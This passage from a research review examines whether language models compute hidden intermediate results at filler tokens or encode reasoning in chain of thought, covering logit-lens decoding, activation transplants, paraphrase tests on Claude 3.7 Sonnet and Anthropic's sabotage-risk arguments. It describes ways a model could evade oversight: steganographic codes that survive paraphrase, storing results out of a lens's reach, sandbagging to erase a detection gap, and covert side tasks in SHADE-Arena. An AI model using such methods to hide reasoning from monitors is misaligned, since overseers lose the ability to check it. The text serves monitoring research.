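The smaller changes need some caution. The researchers describe their error margins as 95% intervals, but with 1,000 problems per test, most of the printed margins match a single standard error, which is about half as wide. The gains of around ten points are still well outside the wider 95% interval, while changes of three or four points are close to its edge.

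The best kind of filler differs from model to model. Counting numbers helped Claude Opus 4.5 most but did nothing for Qwen3-235B on multiplication in the same setup. Worked examples in the prompt also matter. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but all 17 raised it when there were ten. Opus 4.5 was less sensitive, and no kind of filler lowered its accuracy.

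*Reading Between the Dots* found similarly uneven results in open models. On a task that required adding two numbers recalled from memory, 50 counting numbers raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Qwen3 480B did not improve on this task but gained about four points on a task about the positions of letters.

Baherwani and colleagues also report that filler sometimes helped a model satisfy a simple additional requirement without any sign of this in its text.

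They then tried to strengthen the effect through training, without lasting success. During reinforcement learning on multiplication, Qwen3-235B settled within about 30 training steps on color names, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet as filler. It became much better at multiplying, but it improved just as much without filler. In a test on 10,000 problems after training, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference well within chance. Fine-tuning on another model's filler had failed in the same way.

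The training raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right more than it raised single-attempt accuracy. The researchers speculate that filler lets the model explore several candidate answers at once, the kind of parallel work that dots allow in theory, but they have no direct evidence for this.

In another series of runs, they rewarded Qwen3-235B for getting a second question right while writing its reasoning about a first one. The rewards gave it an incentive to move work on the second question into its reasoning about the first, but it never did. In one run it found a way to score well with an almost empty first passage, but replacing that passage with a single random token worked just as well. These are failures of particular training setups on one model, and a developer who wanted this ability might find a better setup.

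### Extra computation or a better prompt?

Filler might help even if the model computes nothing at the extra positions. A row of numbers could change the style of the reply, shift attention away from distracting parts of the prompt, or signal that a careful answer should follow. If so, a gain from filler would show only that the original prompt was poor.

Some results look like this. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, with smaller models tending to gain most. Such questions often depend on recalling a fact, and it is hard to see how parallel computation would help with that. Shi and colleagues (2025), cited by Baherwani and colleagues, traced gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in MLP activations and reproduced the gains by changing the activations directly, without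 adding tokens.

Filler can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to calculation. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied correctly 90.6% of the time after ten examples, but its accuracy fell to zero when the filler was animal names, because the names made it stop using the short answer format and produce very long replies.

Two controls on Opus 4.5 count against a pure prompt effect. The usual instructions told the model that it could use the filler to process the problem. Removing this hint made almost no difference, as the gain on multiplication was 9.0 points without it and 8.9 with it. Moving the filler in front of the question, however, removed most or all of the benefit:

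| Filler (the word "pause") | Multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | +8.9 | +6.7 |
| After the question, no hint | +9.0 | +5.9 |
| Before the question | +1.6 | −1.6 |

This dependence on placement would be expected if the model works on the problem at the filler positions, because positions before the question cannot attend to it. *Reading Between the Dots* reports the same dependence in open models and, like Greenblatt, found that gains grow smoothly with the amount of filler. If filler only signaled the model to be careful, it should work in either place and should not need a hundred tokens. The placement test is not conclusive, because filler after the question also changes the distance between question and answer and the text just before the answer.

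A more direct test is to leave the filler in place but prevent it from attending to the question. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, but Baherwani and colleagues did it with Qwen3-235B by blocking attention between chosen parts of the text. On multiplication without worked examples, adding counting numbers as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the filler could not attend to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%.

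The vectors at the filler positions must then have been practically the same for every problem, because no information about the problem could reach them. They can't have contained partial products or any other problem-specific results. At least in this setting, the gain came from something else, which the researchers suggest was a redistribution of attention or an effect of position.

In a second set of runs, they blocked only the question. Accuracy was 42.1% without filler, 50.4% with it and 49.5% with the block in place, so most of the gain again survived. (The starting accuracy is much lower than in the first set for what appears to be the same condition, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

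There is some evidence in the other direction from the same model on a different task, counting variables in code. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's activations at the filler positions 70% of the time when the filler was animal names, which helped the model a lot, and 55% of the time when the filler was Fibonacci numbers, which helped it little. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers caution that the model may not use the information the classifier finds.

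The objection explains most or all of Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication without examples, and probably much of small models' gain on knowledge questions. It fits Opus 4.5 less well, because placement matters so much for that model and almost any filler helps, but nobody has published the masking test on it. Accuracy alone can't settle whether the objection holds, but researchers have also looked for the intermediate results themselves in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

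### What an immediate answer tells an overseer

Most of these measurements concern mathematics, because the answers are easy to check. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) instead asked about future events, and compared a model's immediate answers with those it gave after reasoning. The immediate answer matched the model's most frequent answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 56% of those about the first quarter of 2026. Reasoning mostly made the model more certain of the answer it already favored.

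On the matching questions, the model could have reached its forecast without writing anything. Its CoT might still describe its reasons accurately, but an overseer cannot infer this just because the model wrote one. A paraphraser that reworded every sentence would probably leave most of these forecasts unchanged, since they hardly depended on the text.

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 was safe to deploy partly because the model has low no-CoT ability. The company reasons that a model that can do only a few minutes' worth of mathematics without writing is probably too weak to repeatedly work out a complex sabotage plan without leaving visible traces. This is a reasonable use of the measure, because such a plan needs many dependent steps. In Anthropic's direct tests, the model also did poorly at sabotage tasks when monitors watched its reasoning or when it could not reason in text.

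Results on mathematics are still only indirect evidence about sabotage. In its update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not broadly assessed which sabotage-relevant tasks a model can do without extended thinking. It expects that any computation at filler tokens "must be almost strictly parallel" and therefore poses much less risk than ordinary reasoning, but adds that subtle sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) may not take much sequential reasoning.

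Accuracy on hard problems without chain of thought shows how much of the fare calculation the booking assistant has to write out. The relevant test for its choice of ticket is whether it picks the same one with and without written reasoning.

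## DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2: intermediate results found behind filler tokens

The weights of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, are public, so outside researchers can inspect their activations. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Kaley Brauer, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks report that they could read the intermediate results of simple calculations from the activations at the filler tokens. Replacing those activations also changed some of the models' answers.

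### Four kinds of question

The researchers chose questions with a known intermediate result so they could check their findings. The table gives accuracy with and without filler tokens.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
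| A letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The first three tasks require the model to recall something, such as Mozart's age at death (35). In the last task, every number comes from the prompt. The model has to work out 2 × 51 = 102, 102 − 21 = 81, 3 × 81 = 243 and 243 − 79 = 164, and ignore variables in the prompt that the question doesn't need. Kimi K2 received an easier version with smaller constants, so its results on this task can't be compared with DeepSeek V3's.

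Each prompt contains an instruction to answer immediately and five solved examples. The question is followed by the label "Filler:" with a row of dots, numbers or letters, and then the label "Answer:".

With counting numbers as filler, 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers on two facts changed from wrong to right, but many others changed from right to wrong, so the net gain was small.

### The logit lens

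After the last layer, a transformer normalizes its vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two operations to a vector from an earlier layer. If "74" gets the highest logit of all numbers at layer 50, the residual stream probably contains the number 74 at that layer. This works because all layers add to the same stream, so a result is often in a recognizable form well before the last layer. The lens needs no training, but it is unreliable in early layers.

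Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had already used the lens on a small transformer trained to solve 3SUM with filler tokens. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and used the lens to recover the English words from its activations. Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to much larger models that had no special training with filler tokens.

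### Tungsten plus carbon

Tungsten has atomic number 74 and carbon has 6, so the answer is 80. Brauer and colleagues did not trace this particular sum. They measured where such values appear on average, using the 244 questions out of 1,000 that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots. For tungsten and carbon, the averages suggest this path:

| Value | Where it is easiest to read | Layer | Share of questions with the right number on top |
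|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | The "Filler:" label | 50 | 78.7% |
| 6 | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| 80 | The position that produces the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

Each value appears later in the text and in a higher layer than the one before, which is the direction information can travel in a transformer. But these are only the layers where each value is easiest to read, and the model may have computed it earlier.

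Without filler tokens, the model still forms the sum at the answer position, but the two addends are harder to read there and don't have separate places.

When the model gives a wrong answer, the addends are usually still there but the sum is missing. On DeepSeek V3, the correct sum was among the two strongest numbers for 21.7% of the questions it got right and 2.0% of those it got wrong. Both addends were in the top two for 34% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, probably because the sum no longer took one of the two places. So the model had usually retrieved numbers such as 74 and 6 but failed to add them. For questions about capital cities, however, the intermediate results were harder to read when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the model sometimes hadn't retrieved the city.

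These locations don't depend much on the choice of lens. A more elaborate lens, which accounts for how a change at one layer affects later layers, gave the same positions and layers for all three values. The main analysis used compressed copies of the models, with most weights stored in 4 bits. When the researchers repeated it on DeepSeek V3 at its original precision, only the best position for the second addend moved, by four places.

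### From the question to the dots to the answer

Attention patterns suggest that the values reach the answer through the filler, which seems to replace much of the direct route from question to answer. The answer position always directs most of its attention, about 70–90%, to the instructions and the solved examples. Without filler, the share going to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, the question gets 3–4% at that layer, while the filler gets 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The dots in turn attend to the question and to earlier dots.

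Attention weights show which positions a layer reads from, but not whether that information affects the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues swapped the contents of the dots.

### Transplanting the cache

The test uses pairs of questions that differ in one value. For example, the first question (the target) might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the second (the donor) for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. The researchers run the model on both, then replace the target's keys and values at the filler dots, in every layer, with the donor's. The target prompt's text and the rest of its cache stay the same. If the dots contain nothing specific to the question, the answer should not change.

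The researchers measured how the donor's answer, here 107, ranked among the model's possible next tokens, with rank 1 being the most likely.

| Task | Pairs | Rank of the donor's answer | Model gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, 100 dots | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, first one changed, 50 dots | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
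| Two facts, second one changed, 50 dots | 436 | 90 → about 32 | 2.8% |

The donor's answer became much more likely in every case, but the model seldom switched to it completely, probably because the original question is still in the prompt and the answer position gets conflicting information. On the equations, the transplant changed 34.7% of the answers, mostly to a number that was neither the original answer nor the donor's. With one fact, complete swaps rose to 22% in pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

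The two-fact transplants also tested whether the lens had found the positions that affect the answer. At 12 of the 53 positions in the filler region, the lens showed the first addend in at least 15% of questions. Transplanting only these 12 moved the donor's answer up by 65 ranks, compared with 70 for the whole region. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up by 12 ranks and never produced a complete swap.

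This is strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses question-specific results at the dots. It partly answers the objection that filler merely improves the prompt, which explained most of Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication. It doesn't prove that these results cause the gain in accuracy. The model may do some work at the dots that it could have done at the answer position, and a transplant would then disrupt the answer even if the dots had not improved it. Blocking the dots from attending to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did with Qwen3-235B, would test this on DeepSeek V3.

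Their own transplants in Qwen3-235B gave a less clear-cut result. On the variable-counting task, they copied activations from a run with animal names as filler into a run with Fibonacci numbers, which help less. Copying them in layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying them in layer 70 or above made the model worse. Copying activations at a single position was never enough. They point out that activations in early layers may steer later computation without containing any intermediate results.

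### A decoder that doesn't know the answer

Someone who uses the logit lens to check for 74 has to know in advance that 74 is the right number. An overseer often won't, so Brauer and colleagues built a decoder that needs only the activations and no training:

1. It applies the lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60.
2. At each position and layer, it subtracts every token's average probability over all questions. This weakens tokens that appear whatever the question is, such as punctuation.
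3. It adds up the remaining scores and keeps the 50 highest tokens.
4. A second language model, the judge, receives this list without the question or the answer, and guesses which numbers or names the first model was using.

One list starts with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". It also includes "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium" a little further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. "Californ" presumably comes from californium, whose atomic number, 98, is the sum of the other two.

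The table shows how often the right value was among the top two tokens or the judge's first two guesses. For two facts, both addends had to be among those two. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
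| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Sonnet's rates of 82–94% cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and Sonnet got two guesses when there was one value to find. Its first guess was right 84% of the time on one fact. On the equations, the scored value was the middle one (81 in the example), which was the top number in 55% of cases. In most other cases, the top number came from the next step of the same calculation.

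A judge can also guess well without evidence, so the researchers ran three controls. When they gave it the token list from a different question, it was right about 1% of the time. When they kept only the numbers in the two-fact lists, Sonnet did no better than the top two tokens alone (36.4% on DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% on Kimi K2). When they kept the words but replaced both addends with random numbers, Sonnet's accuracy fell to 39.2% on DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% on Kimi K2.

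Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects values from the list rather than generating them. The third control only partly supports this. On DeepSeek V3, Sonnet still named both addends in 39% of the cases where the researchers had removed them, probably because it recognized the elements' names and knew their atomic numbers. But those names are in the question, so finding them at the dots shows only that information from the question reaches those positions, not that the model has looked up the atomic numbers. The equations give the cleanest evidence because their variable names are nonsense, the judge adds almost nothing, and the decoder still finds a computed value 82% of the time.

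The subtraction in step 2 does not always help. With ten dots as filler, it raised Sonnet's two-fact accuracy on DeepSeek V3 from 73.8% to 82.4%. With counting numbers as filler, it suppressed digits that were also intermediate results, so the share of cases in which Haiku's first ten guesses included both addends fell from 90.6% to 79.1%. An overseer who doesn't know what the model is computing would have to try both with and without the subtraction.

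### How the dots differ from a written derivation

The researchers also compared how DeepSeek V3 solves the equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning, using 500 examples of each. When the model writes its steps, each value becomes readable just before the token that states it. When it answers immediately without filler, all the values form at the answer position, with values from earlier steps in lower layers and those from later steps in higher ones. With dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the filler.

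Filler therefore seems to spread out the calculation of a single pass, as the theory of padding predicts. Even with dots, 243 has to form in a higher layer than 81. Brauer and colleagues describe this comparison as visual and based on averages for one task, and they don't claim to have shown that the two algorithms differ.

The task with the longest chain gained most from filler tokens, which is puzzling because these tokens add no depth. One possible explanation comes from the forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, which argues that a model can sometimes replace a sequential step with parallel work. The model computes the next step for every possible result of the previous one, then discards all but one. In the equations, DeepSeek V3 might evaluate several variables at once while still finding the one it needs. The decoder results neither confirm nor exclude this.

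Training a model to reason in text doesn't seem to remove its ability to compute at filler tokens. When the researchers suppressed the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to write long chains of thought, filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. Filler also helped when the model wrote it itself. In replies that followed the requested format, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting numbers. Using the logit lens without a judge, the researchers found both addends of the model's two-fact sums among the top two numbers 80.6% of the time.

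### From an addend to a motive

All four tasks break down into values that a single word or number can name, and the models had no reason to hide those values. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to such conditions. The lens cannot detect computation in the attention patterns, or in parts of the vector that don't affect token scores. No single token stands for a probability distribution or an intention to deceive. The researchers suggest that a capable judge might infer a goal from related words, but they haven't tested this.

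Suppose the decoder found "commission" in the booking assistant's activations. The word might be there only because the ticket data mentions commissions, just as the names of elements come from the question. Even if the assistant had compared the two commissions, the comparison might not have determined its choice. An overseer could learn more from a transplant, by running two bookings that differ only in which operator pays more, swapping their activations, and checking whether the choice changes. But the overseer would first have to suspect that the commission mattered, which is much harder than knowing that a sum has two addends.

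### What activations add to the text

A row of ten dots is the same whether the answer is 80 or 112, so any method that analyzes only the text of the dots must give the same result for both questions. A reader who has seen the question could look up the atomic numbers, 74 and 6, but could not tell from the dots whether the model had retrieved them. If the model answers 81, the text shows only that it was wrong, while the activations can show that it retrieved both numbers but failed to add them correctly.

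Activations can also help when the model writes ordinary sentences. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, small classifiers trained on activations, to track a model's answer while it wrote its CoT. According to Baherwani and colleagues, the final answer was readable from the activations far earlier than a monitor could detect it in the text. Such a probe might help with the model that could have answered the museum question immediately but writes out all four lines anyway. If "22" is readable before the first line, the model probably didn't need the lines to find it.

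Some of this evidence concerns behavior closer to what overseers worry about. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites Chan and colleagues, who predicted misaligned behavior more reliably from activations than from the CoT. It also cites Mirtaheri and Belkin, who could tell from activations that a hint had changed a model's answer even when the CoT didn't mention the hint. Unlike the logit lens, a probe needs labeled examples of what it should detect, so it may miss a kind of misbehavior that is not in those examples.

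Reading activations also takes more data and more access than reading text. DeepSeek V3 produces about 0.9 MB of residual stream vectors per token at 16 bits per number, so a 50,000-token CoT would produce roughly 44 GB. A monitor could analyze the vectors as they appear and then discard them, but it would have to run alongside the model. A model trained to evade such a monitor might learn to store its results where the lens doesn't detect them. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a better decoder could still find them. Outsiders can read only the text of closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

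## Claude 3.7 Sonnet: testing for hidden information by paraphrase

Researchers test for encoded reasoning by paraphrasing a model's chain of thought. If the model's accuracy depends on more than what the sentences mean, it should fall when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Paraphrasing doesn't require access to the model's activations.

In the museum sum, a model that writes "3 × 14 = 42, 4 × 9 = 36, 42 + 36 = 78, 100 − 78 = 22" could continue just as well from "The adults cost $42 and the children $36, which makes $78 and leaves $22." Both versions contain the same intermediate results and differ only in symbols, word order and layout. A model that did worse with the second version was probably relying on one of the features that changed.

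Encoded reasoning matters because it would let a standard transformer write down intermediate results in a form that only it can decode. Roger and Greenblatt point out that its hidden serial computation could then grow with the number of layers times the number of tokens. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 1,000 tokens of encoded reasoning would allow up to 62,000 layers of hidden serial computation.

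### Two outcomes with several explanations

| Accuracy after rewording | Explanation the test looks for | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The model needed only the meaning of the text | The code survived the rewording, or the model did not need its CoT for these problems |
| Lower | The exact wording carried useful information | The paraphraser lost ordinary steps, or the unfamiliar style confused the model |

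Finding no change in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore informative only on tasks that require the CoT. If a model can solve the museum sum immediately, changing the four lines of its CoT won't affect its accuracy. Experimenters also need to measure accuracy without a CoT, and ideally with filler in its place.

### How much hidden information survives

In the same 2023 study as their test with dots, Lanham and colleagues reworded models' CoTs on mathematics and logic problems and found that accuracy did not depend on the exact phrasing. Roger and Greenblatt inferred that the models of the time probably didn't use encoded reasoning on such problems, so nobody could study it there. They instead asked how much information would survive a paraphrase if a model did hide it in its text.

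To find out, they wrote programs that answered an ordinary question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser reworded the answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding method tried to recover the string. If the string has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a share f of cases, the estimated capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For example, if a 30-bit string survives one time in 20, the capacity is about 1.2 bits. The formula somewhat underestimates how much information gets through, because it treats every imperfect recovery as a total loss.

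Before paraphrasing, some of the methods could hide several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, which is the source of the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that damaged the answers most conveyed more than one bit per answer.

Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, and a kilobyte is about 170 words of English. Three bits are too few for most calculations, but a choice between two options takes only one. A longer text can also carry more in total. A CoT of 50,000 tokens, at roughly four characters each, fills about 200 kilobytes, so at three bits per kilobyte it could carry about 600 bits. Roger and Greenblatt therefore propose rewording the text at many points in a long CoT, so that the model has little hidden information to build on at any one time.

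The estimate could be wrong in either direction. People can write programs that use methods a language model might never learn, which makes the estimate cautious. But a future model might find subtler methods during long training than people can devise.

A paraphraser too weak to notice a code may also fail to find a good replacement for an unusual example, or not understand a program well enough to know which parts it can safely change. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing text that is hard to paraphrase.

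Rewording also lowered the rated quality of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to general requests by 8%, but on mathematics the reworded answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. At October 2023 prices and speeds, having GPT-3.5 reword GPT-4's output would have added about 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time.

### Training one model on another's reworded reasoning

Reasoning models made the question more pressing. Reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers, and a private code could help them get there. In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger tested whether the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned one. "Scratchpad" is Anthropic's word here for the CoT. The experiment had four steps:

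1. Roger collected 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved a mathematics problem correctly.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reworded each of them from beginning to end.
3. He fine-tuned the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, to write reasoning like the reworded scratchpads. He fine-tuned another copy on the originals.
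4. He compared the two on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using a sample of 1,500 and counting only exactly matching answers.

If the original wording contained a useful code, the copy trained on it could learn the code and should score higher than the other copy, which would have only the meaning to learn from.

The test depends on how thoroughly the paraphrasing removes regular patterns. If the paraphraser always replaced one pattern with the same other pattern, the code would survive in a new form that the base model could learn. Roger therefore had the paraphraser follow standardization rules and sampled its output with some randomness. He also asked for common formats, since base models imitate unusual styles less well. He excluded both the original and the paraphrase if the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter, which happened about one time in ten.

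The two copies had very similar scores, and Roger concluded that encoded reasoning does not play a significant role in how this version of Claude solves MATH problems.

In one published example, finding csc 330°, the paraphraser kept the steps of the calculation, from 330° = 360° − 30° to the correct result of −2. It removed most of the conversational tone and labelled steps with phrases such as "Doing substitution". It also changed the meaning in places. After the result of −2, the original has "Actually, hang on" followed by a check of the correct computation, and the paraphrase changes this to "This is wrong." The model trained on the paraphrases made a similar error in its own attempt at the problem. It found the correct coordinates for the angle and then rejected them with the words "This is wrong." The paraphrases were therefore somewhat worse training material than the originals, whether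 or not the originals contained hidden information, and this could account for a small drop in accuracy.

### Controls and variants

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Empty scratchpad | Poor accuracy |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000 instead of reasoning | Poor accuracy |
| Four weaker base models | Much lower accuracy, but little difference between original and reworded text |
| Rewording in separate chunks, with slightly different instructions | Lower accuracy, especially for small models |
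| Deleting 5% of the words at random | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Deleting 20% of the words at random | Much lower accuracy |

The first two results show that these models needed the content of their written reasoning to do well on MATH. Roger estimates that using a CoT raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. So the models ignoring what they wrote can't explain the close scores, nor can extra positions for computation explain the benefit of the CoT.

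Rewording in chunks gave a less reassuring result. The paraphraser handled each chunk separately, so the style varied more within a scratchpad, which makes the text harder for a base model to imitate. A code is also less likely to survive, because the paraphraser is less likely to replace a pattern the same way every time. Chunked rewording may therefore be the stricter test, but the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because of the style or because information was lost. The comparison is also inexact because Roger did not filter these paraphrases by length, which he notes makes the chunked version look slightly better than it should.

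For the word-deletion test, Roger used only one of the weaker base models. If the original wording had contained a fragile code, deleting words should have damaged the originals more than the paraphrases, which had already lost the code. He found no significant difference, but he calls this evidence ambiguous because base models have trouble learning from any badly damaged text.

Two design choices somewhat weaken the main result. The paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from the same family as the model whose scratchpads it reworded, so it might have recognized a code and preserved it. Roger thinks this is very unlikely, and he used Sonnet because the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely agreed to paraphrase long texts. The model that wrote the scratchpads also had a generous limit on reasoning length. A model under pressure to write less would be more likely to pack additional information into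 each word.

### Rewording during generation

A more direct test would leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet unchanged and reword each paragraph as soon as the model finishes it. The model would then have to continue from the paraphrase, and any code hidden in the wording would be lost before the model could use it. Training a base model on paraphrases tests this only indirectly, because it shows what another model can learn from the text rather than what Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with it.

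Anthropic tried the direct version in an exploratory experiment but found that it distracted the model. Just asking Claude to divide its thoughts into blocks, without paraphrasing them, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. If rewording the blocks had also lowered accuracy, Anthropic couldn't have told how much of the drop came from lost information, because the reworded text would also have been unfamiliar to the model.

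One could solve part of this problem by first training the model to write in blocks and then comparing reworded blocks with untouched ones. But getting the model used to the style of the paraphrases would also require training it on reworded text, which again gives it the chance to learn a code that survives the rewording.

### A rough bound on the contribution of encoding

Paraphrasing may not have removed every trace of a code, so a small gap between the two copies doesn't directly show that a code contributed little. Roger made a rough allowance for this. If the rewording breaks a share b of the links between wording and content, and accuracy falls by g points, the whole code should contribute at most about

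g / b.

From reading the paraphrases, he judged that b was at least 0.2. He put the limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies a measured gap g of about 1.4 points. He did not find 7 points very frightening compared with the more than 50 points that the models gain from reasoning in text. But he said a gap of around 5 points in a future model would worry him greatly, since the same calculation would give a limit of 25 points, about half of the total benefit.

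The calculation is sensitive to the value of b, which is a judgment and not a measurement. It also assumes that breaking a fifth of the links removes at least a fifth of the benefit, which would not be true if the code were redundant. In a sample of 1,500, chance can easily shift a difference of this kind by a point or two, and the formula multiplies that error by five. If the true gap were 3 points, the limit would be 15.

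Roger notes that a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the 50 points, in which case a hidden contribution of 7 points could reflect a larger share of the reasoning than the comparison suggests. His bound is best understood as an argument that encoding was not the main source of Claude's accuracy on MATH, and it does not rule out a small amount of encoding.

### Use in the evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6

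Anthropic later used this kind of test as part of a safety argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 cites an in-house evaluation, based on fine-tuning, in which replacing the model's thinking text with a paraphrase did not reduce its ability to solve mathematics problems. Anthropic concludes that, at least in mathematics, the model doesn't use its reasoning text in ways people can't read.

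Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and it cites studies in which models left out unflattering information. It claims only that if Opus 4.6 doesn't legibly discuss a topic in its reasoning text, the model isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about that topic. Any use the model makes of omitted information has to fit into single forward passes, plus the mostly parallel work it can do at filler tokens.

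This claim depends on both the token bottleneck and the paraphrase test. If the test is unreliable, the model could be doing its serial reasoning in text that nobody else understands.

The inference from mathematics to sabotage is less secure. Anthropic argues that mathematics is among the heavily trained subjects that should benefit most from encoded reasoning, so a code would probably have appeared there first. This is reasonable for codes that arise as a by-product of training for accuracy, but a model solving a MATH problem has no reason to conceal anything, so the test is weak evidence about what it would write if it did. Anthropic's evidence on that point is that it does not directly train its models to make their reasoning look a particular way, and that it knows of no training environments that should give them general malign goals. It does acknowledge one indirect influence on Opus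 4.6, which learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models. Some distant predecessors of those models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

Opus 4.6's poor results on sabotage tasks provide some indirect evidence that it can't plan in a private code. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could think in text that a monitor read, and 16% of the time when it couldn't think in text. If it could plan in a private code, being able to write should have helped it more. But readable thinking can also reveal the side task to the monitor, which could cancel out the benefit of planning. Anthropic did not fine-tune the model for the task and doesn't consider the result strong evidence.

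### The assumption that rewording removes the code

The main criticism of the method comes from Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Anthropic, they write, is the only leading AI company to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning, but its method mixes up properties of the reasoning text with properties of the paraphraser and of the fine-tuning. Each of these can produce a misleading result:

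- **The code survives.** Other researchers have demonstrated hidden codes that resist paraphrasing. The two fine-tuned models would then score the same even though the original model relied on a code.
- **The base model doesn't learn the code.** It sees only a limited number of examples and may pick up the visible reasoning alone. The scores would again be the same.
- **The paraphraser damages ordinary reasoning.** If it removes legitimate steps or writes text that is harder to learn from, a gap can appear where there was no code.

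Roger had already acknowledged most of these problems. The possibility that the base model doesn't learn the code is the most serious for his experiment, because his bound doesn't allow for it. The bound corrects for a paraphraser that removes only part of a code. If neither copy learned the code, the gap and the bound would both be close to zero for any value of b.

Anwar and colleagues propose to compare two readers of the same text instead of two versions of it. One reader is the model under suspicion and the other is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any code the first might use. Both have to answer immediately, once with the reasoning text in front of them and once without it. The difference in how much they gain is the "steganographic gap":

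gap = (suspect's accuracy with the text − without it) − (trusted reader's accuracy with the text − without it).

Suppose the suspect and the trusted reader are both right 40% of the time without the text. With it, the suspect reaches 90% and the trusted reader 60%. The suspect gains 50 points and the trusted reader gains 20, so 30 of the suspect's 50 points, or 60% of its gain, are inaccessible to the trusted reader.

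This method can detect a code that survives paraphrasing, because it doesn't require removing the code first. But the trusted reader must be about as capable as the suspect, or the gap may only reflect a difference in ability. The overseer must also choose a question on which the hidden information would make a difference. A model that suspects a test could eliminate the gap by deliberately doing badly when given the text.

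Codes that survive rewording are more worrying for overseers if models can easily learn to reason in them. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that models find it much harder to learn to reason in disguised text than to pass on a hidden message, although they did learn to reason this way when the cover task made hiding convenient.

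### What a faithful paraphrase has to keep

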